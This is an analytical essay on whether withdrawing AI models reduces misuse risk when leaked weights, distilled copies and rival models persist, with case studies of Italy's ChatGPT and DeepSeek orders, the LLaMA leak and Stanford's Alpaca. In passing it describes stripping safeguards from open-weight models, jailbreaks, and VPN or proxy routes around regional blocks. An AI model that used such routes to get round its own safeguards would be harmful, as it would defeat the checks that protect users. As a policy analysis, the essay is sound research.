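# Whether partial withdrawal of an AI model reduces risk when copies and distilled capabilities persist

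## What partial withdrawal is and how to measure its effect

Partial withdrawal of an AI model means ending some access to the model while other ways to get the same or similar abilities remain. A company might close the website where people use the model, or a government might make the company block users in one country. Anyone who saved a copy, or who can switch to a comparable model, may lose very little. Whether the withdrawal lowers the risk of harm then depends on how many harmful users look for a replacement and what they can do with it.

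### Hosted access, weights and irreversible release

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that fit in a file. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explains in its report on models with widely available weights that training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model.

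Many developers keep their model weights private and offer hosted access. Users send requests through an app, a website or a programming interface, and the provider's or a partner's computers run the model and return the answer, so users never hold a copy of the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

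Every use of a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to do this: blocking particular users or serving only an approved list, capping the number of requests, switching off features, forbidding high-stakes uses, and finally pulling the model from the market or cutting power to the machines. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it produced fabricated information. Both models were so new that few other products depended on them.

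None of this works on a downloaded file, which runs on machines the holder owns or rents and needs no connection to the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and ready to encourage self-harm. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people then downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

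A developer and a hosting site can still remove the original download page. This stops new downloads from that page, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing copies remain and their holders can pass them on. Some developers release models in ways that make even this removal impossible. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

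Calling a model's release irreversible means that no one can guarantee the removal of every copy, but copies of some models are easier to track down than others. NTIA notes that people tend to run large and heavily used models in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more practical for these models than for a small model on a laptop. Dedicated hosting companies also know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

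### What a withdrawal can leave behind

Five kinds of substitute can survive, and a single withdrawal may leave several of them in place.

- Copies of the withdrawn model. These exist wherever the developer published the weights, and they can also come from a leak, as with Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, or from theft. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025.
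- Access from elsewhere. A partner company may go on hosting the model, or the provider may shut out one country and serve the rest. Providers commonly enforce a regional block by rejecting network addresses from the region, so a connection routed through another country can get past it.
- Distilled models, which another developer trained on the withdrawn model's outputs so that they acquired some of its abilities.
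- Rival models of similar ability, hosted or open-weight, from developers who had no part in the withdrawal.
- What users have learned or saved. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity filter of a drug-discovery program and, within hours, had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, a case that Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, discuss. Taking the program away afterwards would not have erased the list.

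A developer can usually end access through its own partners, but it has no authority over a rival's model, and nobody can withdraw a skill. Governments have more power than companies within their borders but very little beyond them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks of released weights spread internationally, so states share an interest in managing misuse of the weights.

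A substitute may exist that a given person cannot use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility and gives costs for early 2025. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware then took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. The chips for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000. A substitute's friction consists of such costs and the skill, time and risk of detection involved in using it. But third-party hosts offered both models for a few dollars or less per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, and small distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model ran on a personal computer. Friction therefore varies enormously between routes, and the one that matters is the lowest-friction route that is good enough for the user's purpose.

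One user's work can also save others from repeating it. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user may be unable to remove the safeguards (refusal training, filters and similar limits on harmful use) from an open-weight model, but if a professional team does it and publishes the result, the ordinary user only has to download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

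### Marginal risk and the baseline

A claim that withdrawing a model reduces risk needs a baseline for comparison. Marginal risk is the difference an action makes to risk relative to a stated baseline. Researchers developed the idea to assess the opposite decision, releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues ask how much open-weight models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. If an open model only repeats biological facts that are on Wikipedia, its marginal risk in that respect is small, even if its answers look alarming in isolation.

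Baselines differ between studies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. For NTIA to call it marginal, a risk of open weights must exceed the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition applies directly to withdrawal. Because released weights are hard to recall, NTIA expects restrictions to be most effective on unreleased models.

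The natural way to measure a withdrawal's effect is to compare the world with the withdrawal to the world without it, including all surviving substitutes in both. People dispute whether a rival's equally risky model should count as an excuse. NTIA, for example, warns that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment of a release into six steps:

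1. Identify the threat: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and which actors with what resources would try.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical (spam filters, for example) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against whatever risk is new, by adapting old defences or building others.
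6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of model. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let non-experts produce them easily. Several of those models ran on a phone or laptop, so the researchers judged it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading, but they thought action against versions tailored to this abuse was both feasible and warranted. They found the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. This second finding applies to the models of early 2024 and rests on an explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Step six is meant to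 expose such assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not show by themselves that open models had added to the risk, not that the studies were wrong. The same steps can be used to check claims about withdrawals. Step two then involves estimating how much of the misuse would continue without the model, and step four requires evidence that the withdrawal, rather than something else, changed the amount of misuse.

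### Friction against symbolism

People who expect partial withdrawal to help argue that most people who lose a tool do not look for a substitute, and that many of those who do will give up when it requires money or technical skill. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for this, writing that when sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model, they create "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". In discussing toxin prediction, Anderljung and Hazell grant that rogue actors could train their own models to get around a restriction, but argue that having fewer people capable of causing harm is still desirable. They also mention an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that internet users would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in filtering it. People value spam filters even though some spam gets through.

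Spam is a favourable case for partial withdrawal, however, because its harm grows with the number of messages. Those who regard partial withdrawal as mostly symbolic are thinking of harms where a few people do nearly all the damage. A person planning a serious attack has already accepted expense, effort and legal danger, so one more download will not deter them. Bengio and colleagues add that motivated actors can still obtain copies if someone has stored or rehosted the model. Anderljung and Hazell concede something similar about language models for targeted phishing: attackers with enough motivation would probably retrain a model to write the messages anyway. On this view, withdrawal stops the curious and the law-abiding, while the worst users carry on with a copy that no provider can monitor.

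Both camps can accept that casual users mostly stop and determined users mostly continue. They disagree about which group causes the harm and whether the substitute is more dangerous than the original. Simple arithmetic can separate these questions.

### A simple model

For each group of users, let

harm after withdrawal = harm before × *s* × *q*

where *s*, the substitution rate, is the share of the group's harmful use that moves to a substitute, and *q* is how harmful the moved use is relative to before. If half the use moves and is just as harmful as it was, *s* is 0.5, *q* is 1, and half the harm remains. Adding up the groups gives the total.

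Withdrawal raises a group's harm only when *s* × *q* is greater than 1. Since *s* is a share and cannot exceed 1, *q* must be above 1. Weaker safeguards are the obvious reason it might be. A hosted model may come with filters, monitoring and account bans, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone holding an open-weight model can trivially disable external filters and can train away its learned refusals.

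In an invented example, a hosted model is involved in 1,000 misuse incidents a year, 900 caused by casual users and 100 by determined users. After the model is withdrawn, a fifth of the casual misuse and nine-tenths of the determined misuse move to a substitute. If the moved misuse is as harmful as before, 180 casual and 90 determined incidents remain, so the total falls by 73% to 270.

The effect can also be measured in harm instead of incidents. If the 900 casual incidents together do 10 units of harm and the 100 determined ones do 190, one determined incident is about 170 times as bad as one casual incident. With the same behaviour as before, 173 of the original 200 units then remain, a fall of 13.5%. If the substitute lacks safeguards, so that *q* is 1.2 for determined users, the total is 207.2 units, slightly more than before the withdrawal.

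| What is counted | Group | Before | *s* | *q* | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Casual | 900 | 0.2 | 1 | 180 |
| Incidents | Determined | 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 90 |
| Incidents | **Total** | **1,000** | | | **270** |
| Units of harm | Casual | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Units of harm | Determined | 190 | 0.9 | 1 | 171 |
| Units of harm | **Total** | **200** | | | **173** |
| Units of harm, weaker safeguards | Casual | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
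| Units of harm, weaker safeguards | Determined | 190 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 205.2 |
| Units of harm, weaker safeguards | **Total** | **200** | | | **207.2** |

With *q* at 1 and these substitution rates, the share of harm that remains is 0.2 + 0.7*w*, where *w* is determined users' original share of the harm. The friction camp in effect assumes a small *w*, and the symbolism camp a large one. With the same substitution rates, 27% of the harm remains at *w* = 0.1 and 86.5% at *w* = 0.95. The result is also sensitive to *q* when *w* is large. At *w* = 0.95, total harm exceeds its original level once *q* for determined users passes about 1.16. Casual users have such a low substitution rate that their substitute would have to be more than five times as harmful before the harm they cause increased.

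Murray and colleagues model misuse as the product of the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If *s* covers the number of actors who carry on, *q* is the combined change in the other three factors. A less capable substitute might halve the chance of success but, with no cap on requests, allow three times as many attempts, and *q* would be 1.5. A less capable open model can therefore do more harm than the hosted model it replaces in some uses and far less in others, such as those where one failed attempt exposes the attacker.

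The original model may not have been well protected either. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. If a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past safeguards) already worked on the withdrawn model, losing those safeguards changes little, and *q* depends mainly on capability.

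### What cases can supply and what the model omits

Real withdrawals are most useful for learning about *s*. When a country blocks a chatbot or a site removes a model, researchers can look for changes in traffic, downloads of copies and use of rivals. Those figures mostly cover all users, and harmful users may behave differently. Researchers can learn about *q* by testing the substitute's abilities and safeguards, and by running trials that compare what people can do with and without a model.

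Such evidence is easy to misread in two ways. Misuse of a closed service falls to zero by definition, which does not show where the misuse went. Use that moves to a private copy goes unrecorded, since developers can neither observe a downloaded model nor trace misuse back to its source, as Tse and colleagues stress. Recorded misuse can therefore fall while actual misuse holds steady or grows. Losing visibility can also raise *q*, because the provider has no logs of what people do with a private copy. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a provider that logs requests can help the police find an offender.

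The severity weights are the weakest part of the measurement. Murray and colleagues found so little data on realised harm from AI that they relied on structured expert estimates, anchored in historical attack rates where those existed. For rare and catastrophic misuse, a fall in incidents will rarely establish whether partial withdrawal reduced risk, because there were few or no incidents to begin with.

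The model also leaves out the benefits lost in a withdrawal. Under what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, an intervention deserves more support the more harm the misuse does relative to the good of legitimate use, and the more precisely the intervention targets the misuse. Full shutdown is poorly targeted because it affects every user. If legitimate users in the invented example moved at the casual rate of 0.2 and kept the full value of whatever they moved, 80% of the benefit would be lost and harm would fall by 13.5%. They might well move more readily, since they have nothing to hide, which would make the loss smaller. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that an abrupt shutdown can break products that customers have built on a model, which could cause deaths in some industries.

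Both *s* and *q* describe only a single moment, and both are likely to rise as substitutes improve and somebody publishes an easier version. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, a gap that had been narrowing. A withdrawal may therefore reduce harm a lot in its first months and hardly at all after a year. Those months are valuable if defenders use them, for instance to repair software flaws that a model can find. Using "harm before" as the baseline is also a simplification. If misuse was already growing, the right comparison is with the level it would have reached had the model stayed up.

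Finally, the formula assumes that other developers don't react to a withdrawal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expect a firm that pulls its model to lose customers to competitors, and they worry that cautious companies will fall behind careless ones. A withdrawal could also prompt rivals to tighten their own safeguards, which would lower *q* for everyone who switches to them. Judging each firm alone can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues note that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. Small reductions from withdrawals can add up in the same way. If ten developers offer equally capable models, withdrawing any one of them would change very little, but withdrawing all ten might change a great deal.

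## Italy's blocks of ChatGPT and DeepSeek: access cut in one country

For four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy could not open ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The model kept running, and people in France and Austria could still use it. People in Italy could regain access with a VPN, which made their connection appear to come from another country, so they did not need a copy or a rival model. In January 2025 the Italian regulator behind that block acted against DeepSeek, a chatbot whose weights anyone could download.

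### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an urgent order against OpenAI, and the authority's board ratified it on 8 April (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). In a press statement reproduced by VareseNews (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected and, above all, that it had no legal basis for collecting them. These objections concerned privacy, and the Garante did not argue that the model's abilities were too dangerous to be available in Italy.

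The order restricted OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy from 31 March to 28 April. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI also immediately told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate.

The Garante set out its conditions on 11 April, including an information campaign in the Italian mass media by 15 May, according to the Rome court that later reviewed the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI promised a more visible privacy policy and a new form for EU citizens to refuse the use of their data for training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age verification system and argues that OpenAI would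 not have made such changes voluntarily.

The block therefore had an effect, mainly as a bargaining tool. Italians who returned at the end of April got somewhat better privacy protection, and users elsewhere in the EU gained some of it without losing access. A formula that counts only the use that moves to substitutes would leave out this benefit, because the improvement reached people who kept using the original. The four-week block could not remove personal data that had already gone into training the model.

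### The GitHub study and its revision

A block that begins almost overnight in one country but not in its neighbours is close to an experiment. Two economists at Monash University, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used it to study software developers on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. GitHub records the time of every public action. They published two versions of their analysis, and the second, which replaces the first, reaches a different result.

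Both versions use difference-in-differences. The researchers measure how much activity changed in Italy from the days before the block to the days after it, then subtract the change over the same days in countries that kept ChatGPT. This removes the effect of any slowdown among developers everywhere before Easter.

The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The fall appeared in one measure, the chance that a developer published a "release", a packaged version of a program that others can download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, this chance dropped by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4% per day. No other measure of activity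 changed significantly for these developers, and no measure did for developers who listed no organisation. For 5, 6 and 11 April, the estimated drop in releases was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The 50% figure is fragile because releases are rare. The sample included roughly 960 Italian developers with a listed organisation, so the effect amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days.

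The second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers 36,358 developers and adds Spain to the comparison countries. It compares the four working days from 27 to 30 March with the four from 3 to 6 April, leaving out the weekend and Good Friday. For each day, it records whether each developer produced any output, meaning a change to the code, a closed issue (a reported bug or task), a closed proposal for a change, or a release.

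The paper's second version found no significant change in output across all developers. It estimates a rise of 0.6 percentage points on a base of 23%, with a margin of error that excludes a fall of more than about 4% of that base. Without the time trends, the small rise is statistically significant. Neither estimate suggests a general fall in output. But releases are now only one part of the output measure, so these results do not directly retest the drop reported in the first version.

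The effect differed by experience. Developers with accounts from 2017 or later, whom the researchers class as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, but the effect then shrank. Other developers also accepted more of their proposed changes, which suggests the extra work was not of lower quality. Experienced developers' output did not change significantly. The only clear decline was in closing issues, a fairly routine task, where the daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points overall, from a base of 1.4%.

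Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by giving them code with errors they could not easily spot. They cite an earlier test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also consider the possibility that the chatbot was simply a distraction.

If output stays level after access to a tool is withdrawn, everyone may have got round the block, or the tool may have contributed little in the first place. GitHub records don't show which explanation is right. People in Italy could also use a close substitute without evading the block, because GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which runs on OpenAI technology, stayed available there throughout.

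### VPNs and the price of getting round a block

In the first version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were evading the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere so that someone in Italy can appear to be in France. They used Google's index of VPN searches in 24 other EU countries to estimate what Italy's index would have been without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italy's index was 52 points above that estimate on a scale from 0 to 100. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week.

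Kreitmeir and Raschky made the same comparison for Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by relaying traffic through several volunteers' computers. Ordinary Tor use in Italy hardly changed, but use of Tor "bridges", entry points that are not publicly listed, rose by nearly 10% and stayed up all week. They interpret this as people trying to reach ChatGPT without being refused. That is doubtful, because a bridge hides only the user's connection to Tor. It helps someone on an office network that forbids Tor, but the website they visit still receives the connection from a Tor exit address, which it can recognise and reject.

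The search data are consistent with an obstacle that users had to overcome only once. Finding and setting up a VPN takes an evening at most, and after that each visit to ChatGPT takes almost no extra effort. A burst of searches that fades within a week could mean that people got around the block or that they gave up. The researchers had no daily figures for actual VPN use, so the substitution rate *s* for Italy in April 2023 remains unknown, even for ordinary users.

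Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so people may have evaded the block mostly on private devices at home. The block would then have affected people who follow rules at work more than those who don't.

The study offers at most indirect hints about misuse. It measures the public output of programmers over a few days, and programmers are better than most people at getting round a block. Someone who writes scam messages for a living has no employer's VPN policy to obey and may well already have a VPN for other reasons, in which case getting round the block would have taken a few clicks. Such a person probably did not stay away for four weeks, but no one measured this.

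Unlike most substitutes, a VPN gives its user the original hosted model with the same safeguards, so *q*, the harmfulness of the use that moves, stays near 1. The provider loses only the user's true location. For Italians who used a VPN, the block did not address the Garante's concern, because they still sent personal data to OpenAI.

### Scientists in countries without official access

Italy's ChatGPT block ended too soon to show the effects of a block lasting months. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China's government also restricts it. In 2023, new users needed both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country, so a VPN alone was not enough. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examines whether scientists in such countries used ChatGPT less.

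The researchers could not observe ChatGPT use directly, so they looked for traces of it in preprints, papers that scientists post online before journal review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish each one, and trained a program to tell the polished abstracts from the originals. The program averages the probabilities from four standard text classifiers and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted when the average exceeds one half.

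The detector outperformed two commercial ones, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, both on abstracts it had not seen in training and on a set that included 70 journal papers whose authors had declared AI help. A detector might mistake the English of non-native writers for AI text. On biomedical preprints from before ChatGPT existed, this one wrongly flagged 2.4% from countries without access and 2.0% from countries with it. In the other sample, mostly computing, mathematics and physics, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%, a difference that would, if anything, hide extra use in the restricted countries.

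By August 2023 the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries with legal access. After adjusting for field and month, the flagged share over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was 7.9 percentage points higher in restricted countries for biomedical preprints and 2.2 points higher in the other sample. The gap appeared before 31 August 2023, when Baidu's Ernie Bot became the first major Chinese chatbot open to the general public.

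Higher use where ChatGPT is restricted does not show that prohibition encourages use. Chinese scientists have more to gain from help with English than British ones do, and might have used ChatGPT even more had it been legal. Bao and his co-authors tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher where access was restricted, by 2.2 points. This makes it less likely that the restrictions prevented a lot of use, though South Korean and Chinese scientists differ in more than their access to ChatGPT.

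Which model scientists used is also uncertain. ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of countries in that period. But hardly anyone was using it for abstracts yet. The baseline share of biomedical preprints flagged was 2.6%, barely above the false-alarm rate, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the restrictions. The later gap is much clearer, but by then some scientists may have been using other models. Bao and colleagues think this matters little, because ChatGPT still drew about 90% of Google searches for such tools and its main Western rivals had similar country restrictions.

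The paper lists other limits. Its polishing prompts may not resemble what scientists type, and people with legal access may use ChatGPT for tasks that don't affect the wording of an abstract. Scientists may also be unusually able or keen to find workarounds.

Sellers offered ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses. Intermediaries ran proxy servers that passed requests on to OpenAI, a technique that developers can also use to collect answers for distillation. Workarounds become easier to use over time because later users can buy a route that the first users had to work out for themselves. In July 2024, after continuing to detect traffic from China, OpenAI tightened its blocking of unsupported countries. The preprints in the study end in March 2024, before this change.

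So a restriction that lasted more than a year left plenty of use in scientific writing. The exact substitution rate is still uncertain, because calculating it would require knowing how much these scientists would have used ChatGPT with unrestricted access.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2026) reports that DeepSeek's chatbot reached millions of downloads within days of its global launch. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China.

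According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly serving people in Italy and ordered the companies to stop processing those people's personal data immediately. Its grounds included a privacy policy that was inadequate and available only in English, the storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the companies' failure to answer its main questions.

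The companies thus chose to remove the app before the order was issued. The order binds only those two companies and does not require Italian internet providers to block the website. It also does not cover the model's weights, which anyone may use and modify, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, or the third-party hosts and small distilled versions mentioned earlier.

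Whether this counts as a leak depends on which harm is being considered. The table compares what an Italian user might have done after the order.

| What the user does | Personal data sent to DeepSeek | Access to the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stops using DeepSeek | None | Lost |
| Keeps using the official website, directly or by VPN | As before | As before |
| Uses a copy hosted by another company | None, if the host does not pass it on | Much as before |
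| Runs a copy on their own computer | None | Full for the large model, weaker for small distilled versions |

When a user switches to a private copy, nothing they type reaches DeepSeek, so the privacy harm that concerned the Garante does not occur. In the earlier formula, *q* is zero for that harm, however high the substitution rate. For misuse of the model's abilities, *q* stays near 1 or rises. The order could therefore succeed completely as a privacy measure without reducing phishing, for example. The Garante's powers here concern personal data, and the EU regulates general-purpose models under a separate law, the AI Act.

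It is unclear how far Italian use of DeepSeek fell. The Cross-Border Data Forum article describes the service as "effectively excluded from the Italian market" but gives no usage figures, and the Garante checked the website on the day of the order and found it open.

### Where the two cases stand

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, but the legal case went on for years. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Among other violations, the Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis for training before starting, and had no system for checking users' ages.

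On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled that decision. Under EU rules, a company with a single European base deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it is based. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the judges did not examine whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. They also did not rule on the 2023 block, which was not before them. The Garante could still appeal when the judgment came out.

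The restriction on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT within four weeks to regain its Italian users, but DeepSeek's companies denied having any presence in Italy, which left the Garante with much less leverage over them.

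## Alpaca and Gemma: online versions pulled while the files stayed available

Four weeks before OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights of LLaMA, a language model Meta had intended only for approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies. Later that month, Stanford University closed the public demo of Alpaca, a chatbot its researchers had built on LLaMA, but left the data and training code online. In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from one of its websites because Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against a US senator. The concern with Gemma, and partly with Alpaca, was that people would believe false answers. Casual users are more exposed to that harm than determined ones.

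### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It promised case-by-case access to academics, civil society, governments and industry laboratories under a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* dates the leak to a week later. A BitTorrent link on 4chan led to all four sizes of the model, which ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company had lost control of a proprietary AI model in this way before. Meta didn't deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

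Meta also turned to copyright law. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a project called llama-dl, accusing the project of hosting the model or helping people download it. The firm also alleged that most copies of the project infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedown could affect only GitHub, but by then, CyberScoop reported, the model was also available through several torrents, which have no central host to receive a notice.

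The takedown therefore mainly affected people who would have looked on GitHub and gone no further. Running the model took more skill than finding it, but most of that difficulty disappeared within days, before Meta's notice reached GitHub. Willison (2023) logged the changes in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March a hobbyist reported running a compressed version of the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, at ten seconds per token. The next day another developer released Dalai, which installed and ran LLaMA on a home computer with two typed commands. By 14 March a Pixel 5 phone could produce one token per second.

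In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta to ask what it had done to track the copies. They compared how LLaMA and ChatGPT handled one request, for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and says he needs money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note. One prompt is thin evidence, and the letter also lists frauds and malware that people had produced with ChatGPT. Still, the comparison illustrates how weak safeguards can push *q* above 1.

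### How Stanford built Alpaca

LLaMA was good at continuing a text but often failed to follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fixed this by distillation, training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on answers from text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model.

1. They took 175 seed tasks from an earlier project, each an instruction with an answer that a person had written.
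2. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003 as examples and prompted it for more. This produced about 52,000 different instructions with answers and cost less than $500 in fees.
3. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the results, which means they continued its training on this small, specialised set. The job took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the example answers. If *x* is an instruction and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the OpenAI model's answer, training makes this sum as small as possible:

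loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

Each term in the training loss is large when LLaMA assigns a low probability to the next token of the answer. The training uses only the OpenAI model's text, so once the 52,000 answers exist, OpenAI can shut down the original model without affecting the distilled one. Alpaca's price of under $600 leaves out the largest cost, which Meta had already paid to train LLaMA.

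Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The researchers also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

Alpaca's developers restricted it to academic research because LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and they had not designed adequate safety measures. Their web demo filtered content using OpenAI's moderation service and put a statistical watermark in the output, but they acknowledged that anyone who trained a separate copy could avoid both.

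The Alpaca demo opened on 13 March and closed on 21 March. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the team's reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The researchers added that the demo had mostly served its purpose of presenting their work. The headline of AI Business' *That Was Fast* blamed hallucination, where language models make things up, and the two senators later gave Meta a similar account. The public explanation for the closure therefore soon differed a little from the team's own.

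Stanford had not yet published Alpaca's finished weights because it was waiting for guidance from Meta. An outsider who wanted Alpaca after 21 March had to get LLaMA, either with approval or from the leak, rent suitable chips for an afternoon, and run the published code. Hobbyists with some programming experience could manage that, and their copies had no filter or watermark. The people who lost access were visitors who had typed questions into a web page, and they were the most likely to believe a wrong answer. Any spammers among them lost a free tool but could still pay OpenAI for the model Alpaca imitated.

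### What the imitations copied

Several teams repeated the recipe that spring, and some announced that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and two sizes of LLaMA. They built their main dataset without querying ChatGPT, using about 50,000 conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. Answers that users have already posted online can thus still serve as training data after a developer ends hosted access.

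About 70 paid crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then ran tests with known right answers, including Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia.

| Model | No imitation training | Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | Trained on 6,000 generated factual questions |
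|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
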